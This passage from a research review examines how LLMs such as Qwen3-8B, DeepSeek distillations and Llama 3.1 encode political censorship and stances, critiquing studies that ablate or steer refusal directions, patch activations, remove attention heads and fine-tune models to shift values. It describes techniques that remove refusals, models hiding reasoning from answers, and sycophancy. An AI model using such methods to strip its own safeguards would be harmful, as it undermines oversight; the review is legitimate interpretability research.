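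The best evidence against the conclusion comes from later work on the same model. In *How Alignment Routes*, Frank (2026) subtracted increasing amounts of a political direction, and Qwen3-8B's responses about Tiananmen changed from refusals to evasions to factual answers. If the facts were inseparable from the censorship signal, weakening that signal should have made the answers less accurate.

The wrong events therefore show that pushing hard enough against this direction destroys Qwen's grasp of the topic, but not that deleting the direction would. A direct test would set the component along this direction midway between its values on sensitive and ordinary questions, then ask harmless questions about the same subject, such as which city Tiananmen Square is in. If the model could no longer answer those, the direction would hold facts about the topic as well as its sensitivity.

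### Small changes in the other models

According to Frank, the other three models answered the question once ablation had removed the censorship. The evidence is 32 answers from before the ablation and 32 from after it. Accurate answers rose from 15 (46.9%) to 17 (53.1%), partly factual answers rose from five to seven, and evasions fell from six to four. None of the answers described a wrong event, in clear contrast to the Qwen results, but the gain of two accurate answers could easily be chance.

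The paper doesn't report the intervention's strength or layer for this panel, so a weaker intervention may partly explain the contrast. It is also unclear which models produced the 32 answers, which don't divide equally among three models but would give eight each for four. If the fourth was Qwen3-8B, it produced no wrong events here, which would contradict the main finding. It could also have been Qwen2.5-7B, which appears with GLM, DeepSeek and Phi in another of the paper's comparisons.

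These models also had little censorship to remove. Of 48 prompts, GLM refused five, Phi three and DeepSeek two. In DeepSeek, one control direction changed the number of refusals by two, the same as the original total. In Phi, the sentiment direction at one layer raised refusals from three to seven. Frank treats Phi as a model with no trained political censorship. If that is right, Phi can't be used to test whether such censorship is separable from facts.

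Qwen3-8B refused more often, but the effect of ablation depended on which questions were used to find the direction. Ablating a direction derived from Tiananmen questions alone cut refusals about Tiananmen from roughly 100% to zero. Ablating one derived from eight topics had much less effect on 72 prompts at layer 12. Frank reports a reduction of about 4 percentage points, although the refusal rates given, 23.6% and about 18.4%, differ by about 5. The reduction amounts to three or four prompts, and ablating a control direction changed as many as two.

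Frank suggests that the broader direction dilutes the signal for each topic. It's also possible that the narrow direction mostly represents Tiananmen as a subject. Removing it would then stop the refusals by removing information about the question's subject, which would also make the model answer about something else. In that case, the experiment hasn't isolated a general censorship signal in Qwen.

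A second Qwen experiment used separate prompts to choose the ablation strength and to test it. The unaltered model refused none of the ten test prompts, so the experiment can't confirm that ablation eliminates refusal, although Frank presents it as confirmation. At two of the six layers, the altered model refused one prompt.

### Whether censorship and safety share a direction

*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* notes that refusals of sensitive questions resemble refusals of harmful requests. However, the directions corresponding to these two kinds of refusal are mostly unrelated. Using 120 pairs of safety prompts, Frank found cosines of 0.04 to 0.07 between the two in the middle layers of Qwen3-8B, DeepSeek, Phi and Yi-1.5-9B, and all four confidence intervals included zero.

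GLM was the exception, with a cosine that fell from 0.93 in the early layers to 0.51 around the middle and slightly below zero by the end. The early overlap depended on the choice of political questions, so it seems to reflect particular topics rather than political censorship in general.

Nearly perpendicular directions can still interact in later layers, and Qwen3-8B may be an example. Frank reports that ablating its safety direction also removes political censorship, even though the cosine between the safety and political directions is only about 0.05. "Reduces" would be more accurate than "removes", since 58% of the answers in the table above were still refusals or evasions after that ablation. A model could detect political and harmful content separately and send both to the same refusal mechanism.

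These cosines also don't measure how entangled the political direction is with knowledge. That would require comparing it with directions for facts about the same events.

Frank then tried Qwen's political direction in GLM, and refusals went from five to four out of 48 prompts. The direction had a cosine similarity of 0.004 with GLM's own. Frank takes this as evidence that each lab's training produces its own routing. But separately trained models don't share coordinates, so the hundredth entry of an activation in Qwen has no particular relation to the hundredth entry in GLM. Copying a direction between them would likely fail even if both models censored in exactly the same way.

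Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) solved this problem in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*. They used a crosscoder, a kind of sparse autoencoder that decomposes two models' activations together into features that are either shared or specific to one model. They used the shared features to translate a direction for sycophancy from Llama 3.1 8B to Qwen3-8B, and it made Qwen sycophantic too. Translating political directions this way would be a fairer test of whether labs implement censorship differently.

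### From refusing to slanting

A model can also censor by answering with the official account. Frank gave nine models 16 sensitive prompts in Chinese and had a Gemini model score each answer from 1 (neutral) to 5 (propaganda). All nine scored about 1 on the parallel Western prompts. The table shows four Qwen models' scores on the sensitive prompts.

| Model | Released | Prompts refused, out of 16 | Average slant of the other answers |
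|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | September 2024 | 1 | 4.33 |
| Qwen3 8B | April 2025 | 4 | 4.83 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | February 2026 | 0 | 5.00 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | February 2026 | 0 | 5.00 |

The numbers are weak evidence for the shift from refusal to slanted answers that Frank describes. Slanted answers were common throughout, and the slant was already strong in 2024. Refusals fell by only four prompts between the last two generations, and the judge read two of the answers from Qwen3.5 9B, both short scripts, as partly refusals.

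The judge may exaggerate the slant. In a different set of answers, a human rater agreed with only 14 of the 43 that Gemini labelled evasive in the Party's favour. But the slant isn't just an artefact of the judge, because human reviewers of answers to 32 sensitive prompts in Chinese found propaganda in 94% of Qwen2.5's answers and 78% of DeepSeek's. They found none in GLM's answers and rated 88% of them accurate.

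A model's refusals and slanted answers may have a common source inside it. Using a crosscoder, and without supplying a list of sensitive topics, Jiralerspong and Bricken found a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in Qwen3-8B but not in Llama. Steering Qwen along this feature switched both censorship and government-aligned statements on or off. Their crosscoder is designed to miss fewer real differences between models, but this makes it more likely to label a shared feature as exclusive to one. The feature's absence from Llama is therefore less certain than the effect of steering it in Qwen.

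Removing the refusal direction has a less complete effect, which counting only refusals would not reveal. In Ko's study, a newer Qwen model without that direction still used official names for the events of 1989 as if they were its own. The phrase "an inalienable part of China", or a close variant, appeared in 166 of the original model's 243 answers and 115 of the altered model's.

### Reasoning that stops before it starts

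Cyberey and Evans (2025), in *Steering the CensorShip*, found another sign of censorship in three smaller models that DeepSeek derived from its reasoning model, R1. These models normally write out their reasoning before they answer, but on sensitive subjects they often left the reasoning section empty, which Cyberey and Evans call "thought suppression". The table gives the share of prompts each model refused and the share on which it skipped its reasoning.

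| Prompts | 1.5B: refused / skipped | 7B: refused / skipped | 32B: refused / skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful (513) | 7% / 2% | 23% / 5% | 26% / 3% |
| Harmless (500) | 2% / 3% | 2% / 2% | 2% / 2% |
| Politically sensitive in China (1,455) | 25% / 60% | 32% / 75% | 44% / 75% |

The models skipped their reasoning in nearly all their refusals of sensitive prompts. On a further 33–44% of sensitive prompts, they skipped the reasoning but still answered, often in line with the government's position. The 7-billion-parameter model appears to be the DeepSeek model in Frank's panel, where it refused only 2 of 48 prompts. The ablation would have had more censorship to remove if those prompts had been more like the ones in this larger collection.

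Cyberey and Evans found a direction for thought suppression by weighting each prompt's activation according to how likely the model was to skip its reasoning. Steering the model along this direction made it more likely to skip its reasoning, and steering against it made the model reason. They had earlier applied a similar method to harmful and harmless requests to find a refusal direction in eight ordinary chat models.

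Their method first moves the activation to a neutral point and then adds the desired push, so it separates the effect of removing the signal from the effect of reversing it. At the neutral point, where the signal is removed, the chat models refused about half of the harmful requests, and the DeepSeek model was about equally likely to reason or skip reasoning. The models reliably changed their behaviour only when the push went past neutral, so Frank's results at strengths of 2 and above can't be treated as the effect of simply deleting the signal.

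Cyberey and Evans conclude from sample outputs that the DeepSeek model has knowledge of the topics it refuses to discuss. After steering, for instance, it listed reasons why Tiananmen is a taboo subject in China, including political suppression and government censorship. This is good evidence that the model has some knowledge of Tiananmen, but a few selected examples can't show how much of that knowledge is accurate or whether steering damaged any of it.

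The Taiwan example is harder to interpret. The unaltered model's answer supported the One-China principle. Moderate steering produced an answer that called the issue complex, and stronger steering produced one that recognised Taiwan as an independent nation. The experiment does not show that this last stance was already present but hidden in the model. Strong steering could have created it, just as steering Llama to the right produces conservative speeches.

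*Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) audited DeepSeek's own output, so its evidence doesn't depend on steering. It found few outright refusals, but 11.1% of valid answers contained none of the topic's keywords even though the model had used them in its reasoning. This gap between reasoning and answer was largest on politically sensitive prompts, especially those that mentioned the Chinese government or called for collective action. Ordinary paraphrase may explain some of the missing keywords, but it wouldn't explain why the gap was larger for these prompts.

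### A signal in the deeper layers

García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus (2025), in *Refusal Steering*, studied three Qwen3-Next models, the largest with 80 billion parameters. They counted state-aligned and evasive answers as refusals, which captures much of the slant that a search for stock phrases would miss. By this measure, the largest model refused 92.35% of 340 sensitive prompts. Steering with the most effective direction reduced this to 23.82%, while the model still refused 99% of harmful requests in a standard test.

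This separation between political and safety refusals depended on which direction the team used. The other seven directions they tried on the same model lowered refusals of harmful requests to between 81% and 92%. In the two smaller models, with 4 billion parameters each, the best method lowered these refusals from 98–99% to 78% in one and 55% in the other. The team suggests that small models represent all kinds of refusal in similar ways.

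That result is compatible with the near-zero cosine that Frank found in Qwen3-8B, because the two studies measured different things. Frank's political direction separates sensitive questions from ordinary ones, whether or not the model refuses them, while the direction in García-Ferrero and colleagues separates prompts the model refuses from prompts it answers. Political and harmful content can have separate representations and still lead to the same refusal behavior.

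The difference may also explain why the studies point to different layers. García-Ferrero and colleagues found that activations predicted refusal best at layer 42 of 48, with a correlation of 0.835, whereas Frank found that ablation worked best around the middle of the network. Activations should predict refusal best after the layers that determine whether the model refuses, while ablation should work best before that point.

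García-Ferrero and colleagues also conclude that the refusal signal is spread over many dimensions, unlike the single direction of Arditi and colleagues, because the ten largest entries of the steering vector account for only 1.9% of its total magnitude. But a vector with many non-zero entries, such as $(1, 1, \dots, 1)$, still defines a single direction in activation space.

The 1.9% is also about what chance would produce. Activations in this model have 2,048 entries, and if the entries of a vector that size were drawn at random from a normal distribution, the ten largest would account for about 1.9% of the sum of absolute values. The figure shows that refusal doesn't depend on a few special entries, but it doesn't show how many directions are involved. To find that out, researchers would have to look for further directions that still control refusal after the first is removed, as Wollschläger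 and colleagues did for harmful requests.

### How much of the knowledge survives

García-Ferrero and colleagues believe that the censored models retain substantial knowledge, including knowledge of several viewpoints, but they acknowledge that they did not measure whether the steered answers were true. Their general tests support the claim only indirectly, because none covered Chinese history or politics. Most scores changed little under the best direction, but the score on engineering questions fell from 76.9% to 67.7%, and a loss of that size on history would matter for their claim.

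Frank checked the content of the answers and provides the only direct count of facts lost or kept after a political direction was ablated. The count is hard to use because the Qwen answers come from ablation strengths that do more than remove the direction, and the other models already answered about half the questions accurately before ablation.

Some of the best evidence that censored models keep the facts comes from prompting them without any intervention. GLM-Z1, a reasoning model from the same lab as GLM-4, gave detailed and accurate answers to all 32 of Frank's sensitive prompts in English, including provocative ones about Tiananmen. In Chinese it refused 3 of 16, including ones about Tiananmen and Hong Kong. The facts were evidently in the model, though they might be harder to retrieve in Chinese.

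Ko compared Qwen's answers before and after removing its refusal direction. In traditional Chinese, the original model gave almost the same probability of "yes" to the statement that the army fired on civilians in 1989 (0.57) as to its denial (0.58). After the removal, the model clearly favoured the true statement in both Chinese scripts and in English. The experiment used only three pairs of statements about 1989, but it shows that removing refusal can make a model's factual answers more accurate.

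The altered model still tended to affirm the official account as well as the recovered fact. In simplified Chinese, it answered yes with a probability of 0.67 when asked whether the 1989 movement was a peaceful pro-democracy movement, and 0.60 when asked whether it was a counter-revolutionary riot.

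## What training changes between recognition and answer

Censored Qwen models keep facts that they leave out of their answers, so post-training seems to have changed how they use some of their knowledge without deleting it. According to the routing hypothesis, post-training did the same to models' knowledge of left and right. Studying an instruct model alone can't confirm this, because the hypothesis is about what post-training changed.

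### The same prompts before and after post-training

In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam compares the base and instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B. To make the instruct version, Meta trained the model on example answers, then on the best of several answers the model had generated. Meta also used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred answer in a pair more probable relative to the rejected one and needs no second model to score them. Meta did not use reinforcement learning.

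The 84 unfinished sentences covered contested policies, historical events, science and everyday subjects such as cooking steak. Tam recorded each model's activation at layer 18 and measured how far it lay along the partisan direction learned earlier from tweets. Positive values are toward the Republican side.

| Reading along the partisan direction | Base | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | −0.500 | −0.011 |
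| Highest | 1.253 | 0.388 |
| Range | 1.753 | 0.399 |
| Average | 0.101 | 0.169 |
| Standard deviation | 0.235 | 0.070 |

The generated text changed along with the readings. The base model's highest reading came from "The Heritage Foundation promotes...", which it continued in the voice of that conservative think tank. Its lowest came from "The ACLU fights for...", which it continued as a member of the civil liberties group, writing "we". The instruct model described both organisations from the outside and listed their positions.

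Three prompts account for 44% of the variance in the base model's readings: the Heritage Foundation prompt, which contributes 29% by itself, and the ACLU and abortion prompts. Without them, the standard deviation would still be about 0.18, two and a half times the instruct model's, so outliers don't explain the whole difference in spread between the two models.

The probe is a bigger problem because it was trained on the instruct model. Tam acknowledges that the base model's scores "should not be interpreted as carrying partisan valence". If post-training rotated the partisan direction, the probe would measure something else in the base model. Training a second probe on the base model's activations for the same tweets and comparing the two directions would test whether post-training preserved the representation. Without that comparison, the compression shows that the models differ along a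 direction whose meaning is known only in the instruct model.

Even in the instruct model, a reading for these prompts doesn't mean the same thing as a reading for a tweet. The average reading was −0.086 for Democratic tweets and 0.080 for Republican tweets. The instruct model's average for these prompts was 0.169, further to the right than the average Republican tweet, although its answers were neutral.

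Prompt format may also have produced some of the compression. The instruct model's replies start a new sentence ("Medicare for All is a proposed healthcare reform") instead of finishing the opening, which suggests that it received the openings as chat messages. Every chat message ends with the same few formatting tokens. If the readings came from the last token, the base model was read at various ordinary words and the instruct model at the same formatting token each time. Zhao and colleagues found that activations can change considerably between the last word of a request and the last formatting token. The paper doesn't report which token the readings came from. Reading both models at the last word of each opening would remove the doubt.

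### Five policy features

Tam next looked at the five autoencoder features for party themes that the earlier study had found. They were occasionally active in the base model, but in the instruct model all five were at zero on all 84 prompts. Tam takes this to mean that they were completely inactive, not just weakened.

The autoencoder keeps the 64 most active features and sets the rest to zero, so a feature ranked 65th gets the same value as one that didn't respond at all. The values before the cut-off is applied would distinguish these cases.

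The features were hardly active in the base model either. Tam describes seven activations out of a possible 420. One feature was active on the Heritage Foundation prompt. Another was active on three prompts about abortion, the ACLU and Planned Parenthood, and on three about a healthy breakfast, retirement savings and buying a car. A fall from seven to zero is a small change to draw conclusions from.

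Counts of all active features show a much larger difference. Across the 84 prompts, 706 different features were active in the base model and 244 in the instruct model, and on an average prompt the two shared only 18 of their 64 active features. This doesn't fit easily with the claim that post-training left the structure intact, though repeated formatting tokens could also make the instruct model reuse the same features across prompts. The autoencoder learned its features from tweets, so it may describe both models' responses to these prompts poorly.

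To explain why the instruct model's readings were slightly Republican, Tam split the average reading into three parts:

$$h \cdot \hat{\omega} = \underbrace{b \cdot \hat{\omega}}_{0.114} + \underbrace{\sum_i f_i\,(d_i \cdot \hat{\omega})}_{0.041} + \underbrace{\varepsilon \cdot \hat{\omega}}_{0.013}.$$

Here $\hat{\omega}$ is the partisan direction and the other symbols describe the autoencoder as before. The largest part is a constant that the autoencoder adds to every reconstruction, so it can't reflect the content of a prompt. Most of the net contribution from features came from one feature, which responds to numbered points, cited statistics and formal investigative language. Republicans wrote 18 of the 20 tweets that activated it most strongly.

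Tam reasonably concludes that this feature reflects the instruct model's orderly style rather than a conservative stance. The partisan direction therefore partly measures style, and using it to score answers would make a numbered list count as slightly Republican.

### Steering the two models

The steering experiment used 12 prompts, five strengths and six directions: two policy features, three style features and the whole partisan direction. At the highest strength, the feature for attacks on the Biden administration made the base model call federal diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes "a joke". Under the same steering, the instruct model still described what the programmes are designed to promote. With a feature for progressive advocacy, the base model called them a "moral imperative", while the instruct model mentioned systemic barriers but remained descriptive. On the prompt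 about steak, both models gave the usual cooking advice.

Of the three political examples published from the base model, only the "joke" answer clearly changed sides. The model called abortion access "a right, not a privilege" both when steered left and without steering. It had also praised DEI programmes as "not only a good idea" without steering. Tam doesn't report how many of the 12 prompts showed a change, or have anyone rate the slant of the texts without knowing how the model had been steered.

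Tam also concludes that steering moved the two models' representations equally, and that only the instruct model failed to turn this movement into partisan text. But the equal movement is just arithmetic. Adding $\alpha$ times a unit vector $\hat{d}$ changes the reading by

$$(h + \alpha \hat{d}) \cdot \hat{\omega} - h \cdot \hat{\omega} = \alpha\, \hat{d} \cdot \hat{\omega},$$

whatever the model and whatever the prompt. To show that the instruct model carried the partisan signal forward without using it, an experimenter would have to read the signal several layers later, with a probe trained there. If it had already faded, the difference between the models would lie partly in their representations.

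By the same equation, a push of strength 6 along the partisan direction itself should change the reading by 6, because $\hat{d} \cdot \hat{\omega}$ should equal 1. The paper reports a change of 12. The vector used for the readings may have had length 2, or the steering vector may have had length $\sqrt{2}$ and also been used for the readings, in which case the actual push was about 8.5. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) warns that the size of a push becomes unpredictable when experimenters don't normalise their directions.

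A factor of two doesn't explain every discrepancy. The formal-language feature has a reported alignment of 0.027 with the partisan direction, which implies a change of 0.16 at a strength of 6, but the reported change is 0.44. These inconsistencies make it harder to compare this experiment with others, but they don't undermine the contrast between the two models, because both received the same pushes from the same features.

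### Why the same instruct model had changed sides before

In the earlier experiment, Tam got the same instruct model to change sides on Medicare for All and the minimum wage by pushing it along the whole partisan direction. The model also recommended moving to different cities, including Austin, Portland and Seattle when pushed left and Oklahoma City, Omaha and Tulsa when pushed right. Post-training therefore can't have cut every path from the partisan direction to the answer, although *The Neutral Mask* describes the path as severed.

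The earlier pushes were probably no longer in total than the feature pushes, so greater strength probably doesn't explain the difference. The earlier pushes were 15–30% of the activation's length, whereas the feature pushes had a fixed length of up to 6. *Curved Knowledge in Flat Models* (Shin, 2026) measured a median activation length of 28.1 at layer 24 of this model. *Rule vs. Consequence* (Shi, 2026) steered a compressed version of the model with a push of 2, calibrated to about 9–14% of the activation's length, which implies a length of 14 to 22 at an earlier layer. Layer 18 lies between these two layers, so a push of 6 there was roughly 21–43% of the activation's length. These are rough figures from other prompts, but they don't suggest that the feature pushes were small.

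The two kinds of push differed more in direction. At a strength of 6, the anti-Biden feature changed the partisan reading by 1.46, so its cosine with the partisan direction was at most about 0.24, and more than 90% of its squared length lay in other directions. The full length of a push along the partisan direction itself goes toward changing the reading, so a push of 15–30% of the activation's length would change it by about 2 to 8.

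A higher threshold in the instruct model could explain both experiments. Suppose, for illustration, that the base model takes a side once its reading shifts by 1, and the instruct model only once it shifts by 3. The feature push shifts the reading by 1.46, so it changes only the base model's text. A push of 6 along the whole direction changes both models' text. Post-training could raise the threshold by making neutral openings much more probable, so that it takes a larger shift to produce a partisan one.

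An experimenter could test this by pushing the instruct model along the whole direction by only 1.46. If the model stayed balanced, that would support the threshold explanation. If it changed sides, something about the individual features must matter, such as a change in how later layers respond to them.

Prompt format could also explain the conflict. Many of the published answers from the earlier experiment read like web text, such as the left-leaning answer about the American Dream, which is a blurb for a book. The instruct model's answers in *The Neutral Mask* read like an assistant's. If only *The Neutral Mask* used chat format, the earlier experiment may have tested the model outside the conditions in which post-training had taught it to be balanced.

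### What other comparisons show

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied the same pair of Llama models but found directions in each model separately, which the partisan study did not do. The truthfulness direction was the difference between average activations for true and false statements, such as sentences placing a city in the right or wrong country. The base and instruct directions were very similar. A probe trained on the base model classified the instruct model's activations about as accurately as the instruct model's own probe, with differences of at most 3.8 percentage points. Steering the instruct model with the base model's direction worked about as well as steering it with its own.

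Post-training left factual knowledge in the same places. Du and colleagues located it by copying activations from a true statement into a false one, and the resulting maps for the base and instruct models had correlations of at least 0.98. Copying activations from the base model into the instruct model almost always worked, but copying in the other direction often failed. Post-training apparently kept the old representations usable and added new ones that don't work in the base model.

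Refusal changed much more. The instruct model refused 98% of harmful requests. Ablating its own refusal direction reduced this to 1%, while ablating the base model's direction left it at 95%. The base model refused only 21% of these requests, so its direction may have represented whether a subject was harmful more than a decision to refuse.

This matches the routing hypothesis, which predicts that recognition carries over from pretraining and a new signal governs the response. But whether a city is in France isn't a contested question, so the most direct check on Tam's claim would be to run the same tests with a left-right direction.

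Training can also change a behaviour while leaving the related representation almost unchanged. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) trained two models to be less sycophantic, or less ready to agree with a user who is wrong. Sycophantic answers fell from 28% to 2% in Mistral 7B and from 52% to 28% in Gemma 2 2B. The AUC of a probe that transferred between sycophancy and lying changed by less than 0.026, within the preset margin of 0.05. Training on neutral pairs also barely changed the AUC.

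That training used only 1,000 pairs of answers and a restricted kind of weight update, so one might expect it to leave most representations unchanged. The same study also makes a larger comparison between Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B, which share a base model but had different post-training. The newer model was sycophantic about a tenth as often, but the proportion of attention heads shared between sycophancy and lying barely changed.

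*Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) objects to the idea of a neutral core beneath a removable layer of training. Post-training changes the same weights that encode the model's knowledge, and the base model isn't neutral, since its training text already contains norms and omissions. Tam's base model wasn't neutral either, as it took whichever side the opening suggested. The objection is stronger against the word "mask", which implies that something intact would reappear if the mask came off. Still, training can adjust every weight a little and have a large effect on only some functions, which fits well with what Du and colleagues found.

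### Copying post-training into the base model

If post-training adds a routing step, copying the right activations from an instruct model into its base model should bring the new behaviour with them. Chaudhury (2025), in *Alignment Is Localized*, tried this with Llama 3.2 1B, which has 16 layers. The test used 80 examples from Anthropic's collection of human preferences about helpful and harmless answers. Each example has a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$, and the measure was the margin between them:

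$$\Delta = \log p(y^+ \mid x) - \log p(y^- \mid x).$$

Chaudhury replaced the base model's activations with the instruct model's, one layer at a time, and recorded how much the margin grew. The effect was largest in the middle layers. Random noise and the base model's own activations had almost no effect. When Chaudhury mixed the two models' activations, the margin grew with the instruct model's share.

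A low-rank version of the patch worked equally well. When Chaudhury reduced the instruct model's activations at layer 9 to their four main components, the average gain was 161.6, compared with 160.3 for the full activations. The paper gives two figures for the share of the activations' variance that these components cover, about 15% and 98.6%. The result is far more surprising if the 15% figure is right.

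The experiment covers one pair of small models, 80 examples and no political questions. It scores fixed texts, so it doesn't show what the patched model would write, and the margin can grow because the rejected answer becomes less probable. The evidence for a single decisive layer is even weaker. In a regression of the gains on the distance between the two models' activations, only layer 8 had a non-zero coefficient, and it was negative (−0.18), so the gain was smaller when the models differed more at that layer. This would be surprising if that layer held the preference.

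Copying activations back from the base model to the instruct model changed little. Chaudhury takes this as evidence that the preference flows one way, from the instruct model's middle layers to the output. But if the preference existed only in those layers, overwriting them with the base model's activations should have removed it. The instruct model's middle-layer activations seem to be enough to produce the preference in the base model but not necessary for it in the instruct model, perhaps because the instruct model's later layers restore the preference.

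A political version of this experiment would copy the instruct model's activations into the base model while the base model processes "Medicare for All would". If copying only a few directions replaced the partisan continuation with a neutral summary, that would be good evidence for a compact routing signal.

### A gate and its amplifiers

Frank proposed three stages: detection, routing and output. Frank gave Yi-1.5-9B as an example of a model that detects politically sensitive subjects but never learned to censor them. Frank called the stages a descriptive framework and had not observed them as separate parts of a network. Patching a whole layer can't identify which components do the routing.

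In *How Alignment Routes*, Frank studies Chinese political censorship and the refusal of harmful requests to look for the routing stage among attention heads. In the proposed mechanism, a head in a middle layer, called the gate, responds to the sensitive content and helps to start a cascade in which later heads, called amplifiers, strengthen the push towards refusal. In Qwen3-8B, the gate attends to the sensitive word in a political question but to punctuation in a matched ordinary one. The amplifiers attend mostly to formatting.

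Frank combined four tests. The first measures how much each head's output directly favours refusal words over the start of an ordinary answer. The second weakens the detection direction inside one head and measures how much more probable an ordinary answer becomes. The third swaps a head's activation between a sensitive prompt and its matched ordinary prompt, in both directions. The fourth removes the suspected gate and measures whether later heads then contribute less to refusal.

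The first test alone would have missed the gate in Qwen, which ranked 149th among 1,152 heads on 24 pairs of prompts and 292nd on 120 pairs. Only the swapping test revealed it. Frank ran that test on ten candidates, so the other heads could include a stronger gate.

| Model | Share of the gap lost when the gate gets the ordinary activation | Share produced when it gets the sensitive activation | Later heads weakened by removing the gate |
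|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.13% | 0.34% | 5 of 6 |
| Phi-4-mini | 3.37% | 3.31% | 3 of 5 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 8.45% | 1.34% | 2 of 3 |

The gap is the difference between the probability of an ordinary answer after the sensitive prompt and its probability after the ordinary one. Qwen's effect is tiny but unlikely to be chance, since none of 10,000 randomised comparisons matched it. Its relevance to censorship is less clear, because Qwen refused only nine of 120 political prompts, eight of them about Tiananmen. The measurements therefore mostly concern a push towards refusal on questions the model still answered.

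Phi-4-mini refused all 30 harmful requests with or without the gate. Removing a group of heads in the same layer reduced refusals to 28, and removing 26 heads across several layers reduced them to 18. In Gemma, removing a group of heads reduced refusals only from 30 to 29.

A result of 30 out of 30 is compatible with a true drop of up to about 10 percentage points, so it doesn't prove that the gate is irrelevant. It also doesn't prove that another head took over, because the remaining heads may supply enough signal without the gate. Suppose a model refuses whenever its heads supply a total signal of at least 5, and they normally supply 12. If a gate that contributes 1 is removed, the model still refuses, even with no backup. Removing many heads eventually takes the total below 5. With true redundancy, another head would start the cascade when the gate is missing. The partial weakening of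 later heads fits either account. Measuring the probability of refusal instead of counting refusals would help distinguish them, since the probability should fall slightly under the first account and hardly at all under the second.

Frank later had two raters judge a sample of Phi's answers without knowing which intervention had produced each one. They agreed on 194 of 198. Removing the gate alone, or heads within a single layer, had no clear effect, but removing heads across several layers cut refusals by more than half. No condition removed an equal number of random heads, so some of that drop could come from general damage, and a muddled answer might count as a non-refusal.

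In Qwen, the feed-forward layers also supplied about 23% of the direct push towards refusal, and Frank has not broken this share down into neurons or features. Calling the head a "gate" therefore overstates its control. It seems to contribute early to a process that many other components can sustain.

Political hedging may work the same way, though Frank cautions that behaviours other than refusal could be organised differently. If it does, researchers would learn little about where an instruct model's balance comes from by removing one head and finding its answers still balanced. Single-head tests may also become less useful as models grow. In all four pairs of models from the same generation, the strongest head had less effect in the larger model.

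## How well trained stances survive further training and prompting

Phi-4-mini still refused every harmful request after Frank removed its gate head, which is an edit to its activations. Most people who alter a model instead fine-tune it on their own examples, which changes its weights, or prompt it to play a character, which changes only its input. A stance can survive one of these changes but not another.

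Suppose, as an invented example, that a model's log-odds of giving the left-leaning answer to a question are the sum of contributions from 200 neurons:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \sum_{i=1}^{200} c_i, \qquad c_i = 0.01.$$

The total is 2, so the model gives the left-leaning answer 88% of the time. Removing one neuron lowers the total to 1.99, which barely changes that share. But fine-tuning adjusts all the weights that affect the answer at once. If training on right-leaning examples lowers each neuron's contribution by 0.015, the total falls to −1 and the left-leaning share falls to 27%. A stance spread over many neurons can therefore survive the loss of any one of them and still be reversed by a small change to all of them.

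Refusal differs in that it can withstand ordinary harmful prompts yet disappear when one direction is ablated. Persona prompts don't change the model's weights, so its usual answers return when the prompt is removed, however far the persona had shifted them.

### A few conflicting examples

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) directly tests how well value training survives later training. Midtraining is a stage between pretraining and post-training in which a developer trains the model on documents about the behaviour the developer wants. The team invented a shipping world where the model assigns crews to trading runs. A charter gives priority to qualified crews that have had fewer runs that year, and it never mentions cost. The rival motive is to hire the cheapest crew.

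The team trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion weights, on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow the charter. After some general instruction training, the model learned from 8,192 example assignments in which the charter and the lowest price pointed to the same crew. In new cases where the two disagreed, it followed the charter 90% of the time. When the team replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with ones that favoured the cheaper crew over the charter's choice, that figure fell to 13%. A model midtrained on profit chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time, which fell to 46% after the opposite change.

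The value training was stronger than the 2% figure suggests, because the other 98% of the examples fitted both motives equally well. Only the 164 examples in that 2% showed which motive to follow, yet they had more effect than a body of documents thousands of times their size.

In conversation, the two charter-trained models answered questions on the charter's clauses about equally well and endorsed the charter at similar rates, although one of them now mostly didn't follow it when assigning crews. A political questionnaire could fail to detect this kind of change, because a model might keep giving the same answers about fairness in taxation after fine-tuning had changed how it drafts a tax policy.

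The experiment is limited evidence about political stances because most conditions had only one training run and the charter was fictional, so no pretraining text supported it. A great deal of pretraining text supports a view on abortion, which might make that view harder to displace.

Older work on real political questions also found large effects from little data. *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5 on about 1,000 left-leaning or right-leaning answers about a single topic, after filtering out questions that touched on the other topics. GPT-4 then labelled the models' answers on six topics, giving a score from −1 (left) to +1 (right). Training on one topic also shifted the models' answers on the others. For example, GPT-3.5 became strongly right-leaning on science after training on right-leaning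 answers about race. InhibitFT was a later attempt to limit this spillover.

Chen and colleagues also varied the amount of training data. They trained Llama on answers about gender and measured its stance on the economy, race and immigration. On the economy and race, 100 examples were enough to shift the score considerably in either direction. Llama had been fairly neutral on immigration, where 100 left-leaning examples moved its score to about −0.7 and 100 right-leaning ones had almost no effect. So its neutral stance was harder to shift to the right, but not stable in general. Training on 1,000 partisan answers mixed with about 50 times as many ordinary instructions still shifted the model's stance substantially. As in the shipping experiment, the ordinary examples contained little that could counteract the partisan ones.

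These scores probably overstate how partisan the models became in normal use. The published test prompt asked for an answer that reflects "a distinct political ideology", with neutral as one of the choices. Fine-tuning may have changed which ideology a model picks when told to pick one, which is a smaller change than making it volunteer a partisan answer to a plain question. The models also shifted on the Political Compass Test, but that test forces a choice too.

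### When post-training sets a stance

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, avoided that problem by asking 550 open-ended questions on 11 topics. They started from Llama 3 and Qwen3 base models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and measured the probability of a supportive, neutral or opposing answer at intervals during post-training. GPT-4o classified the answers, and its labels matched the researchers' own in 92 of 100 checks.

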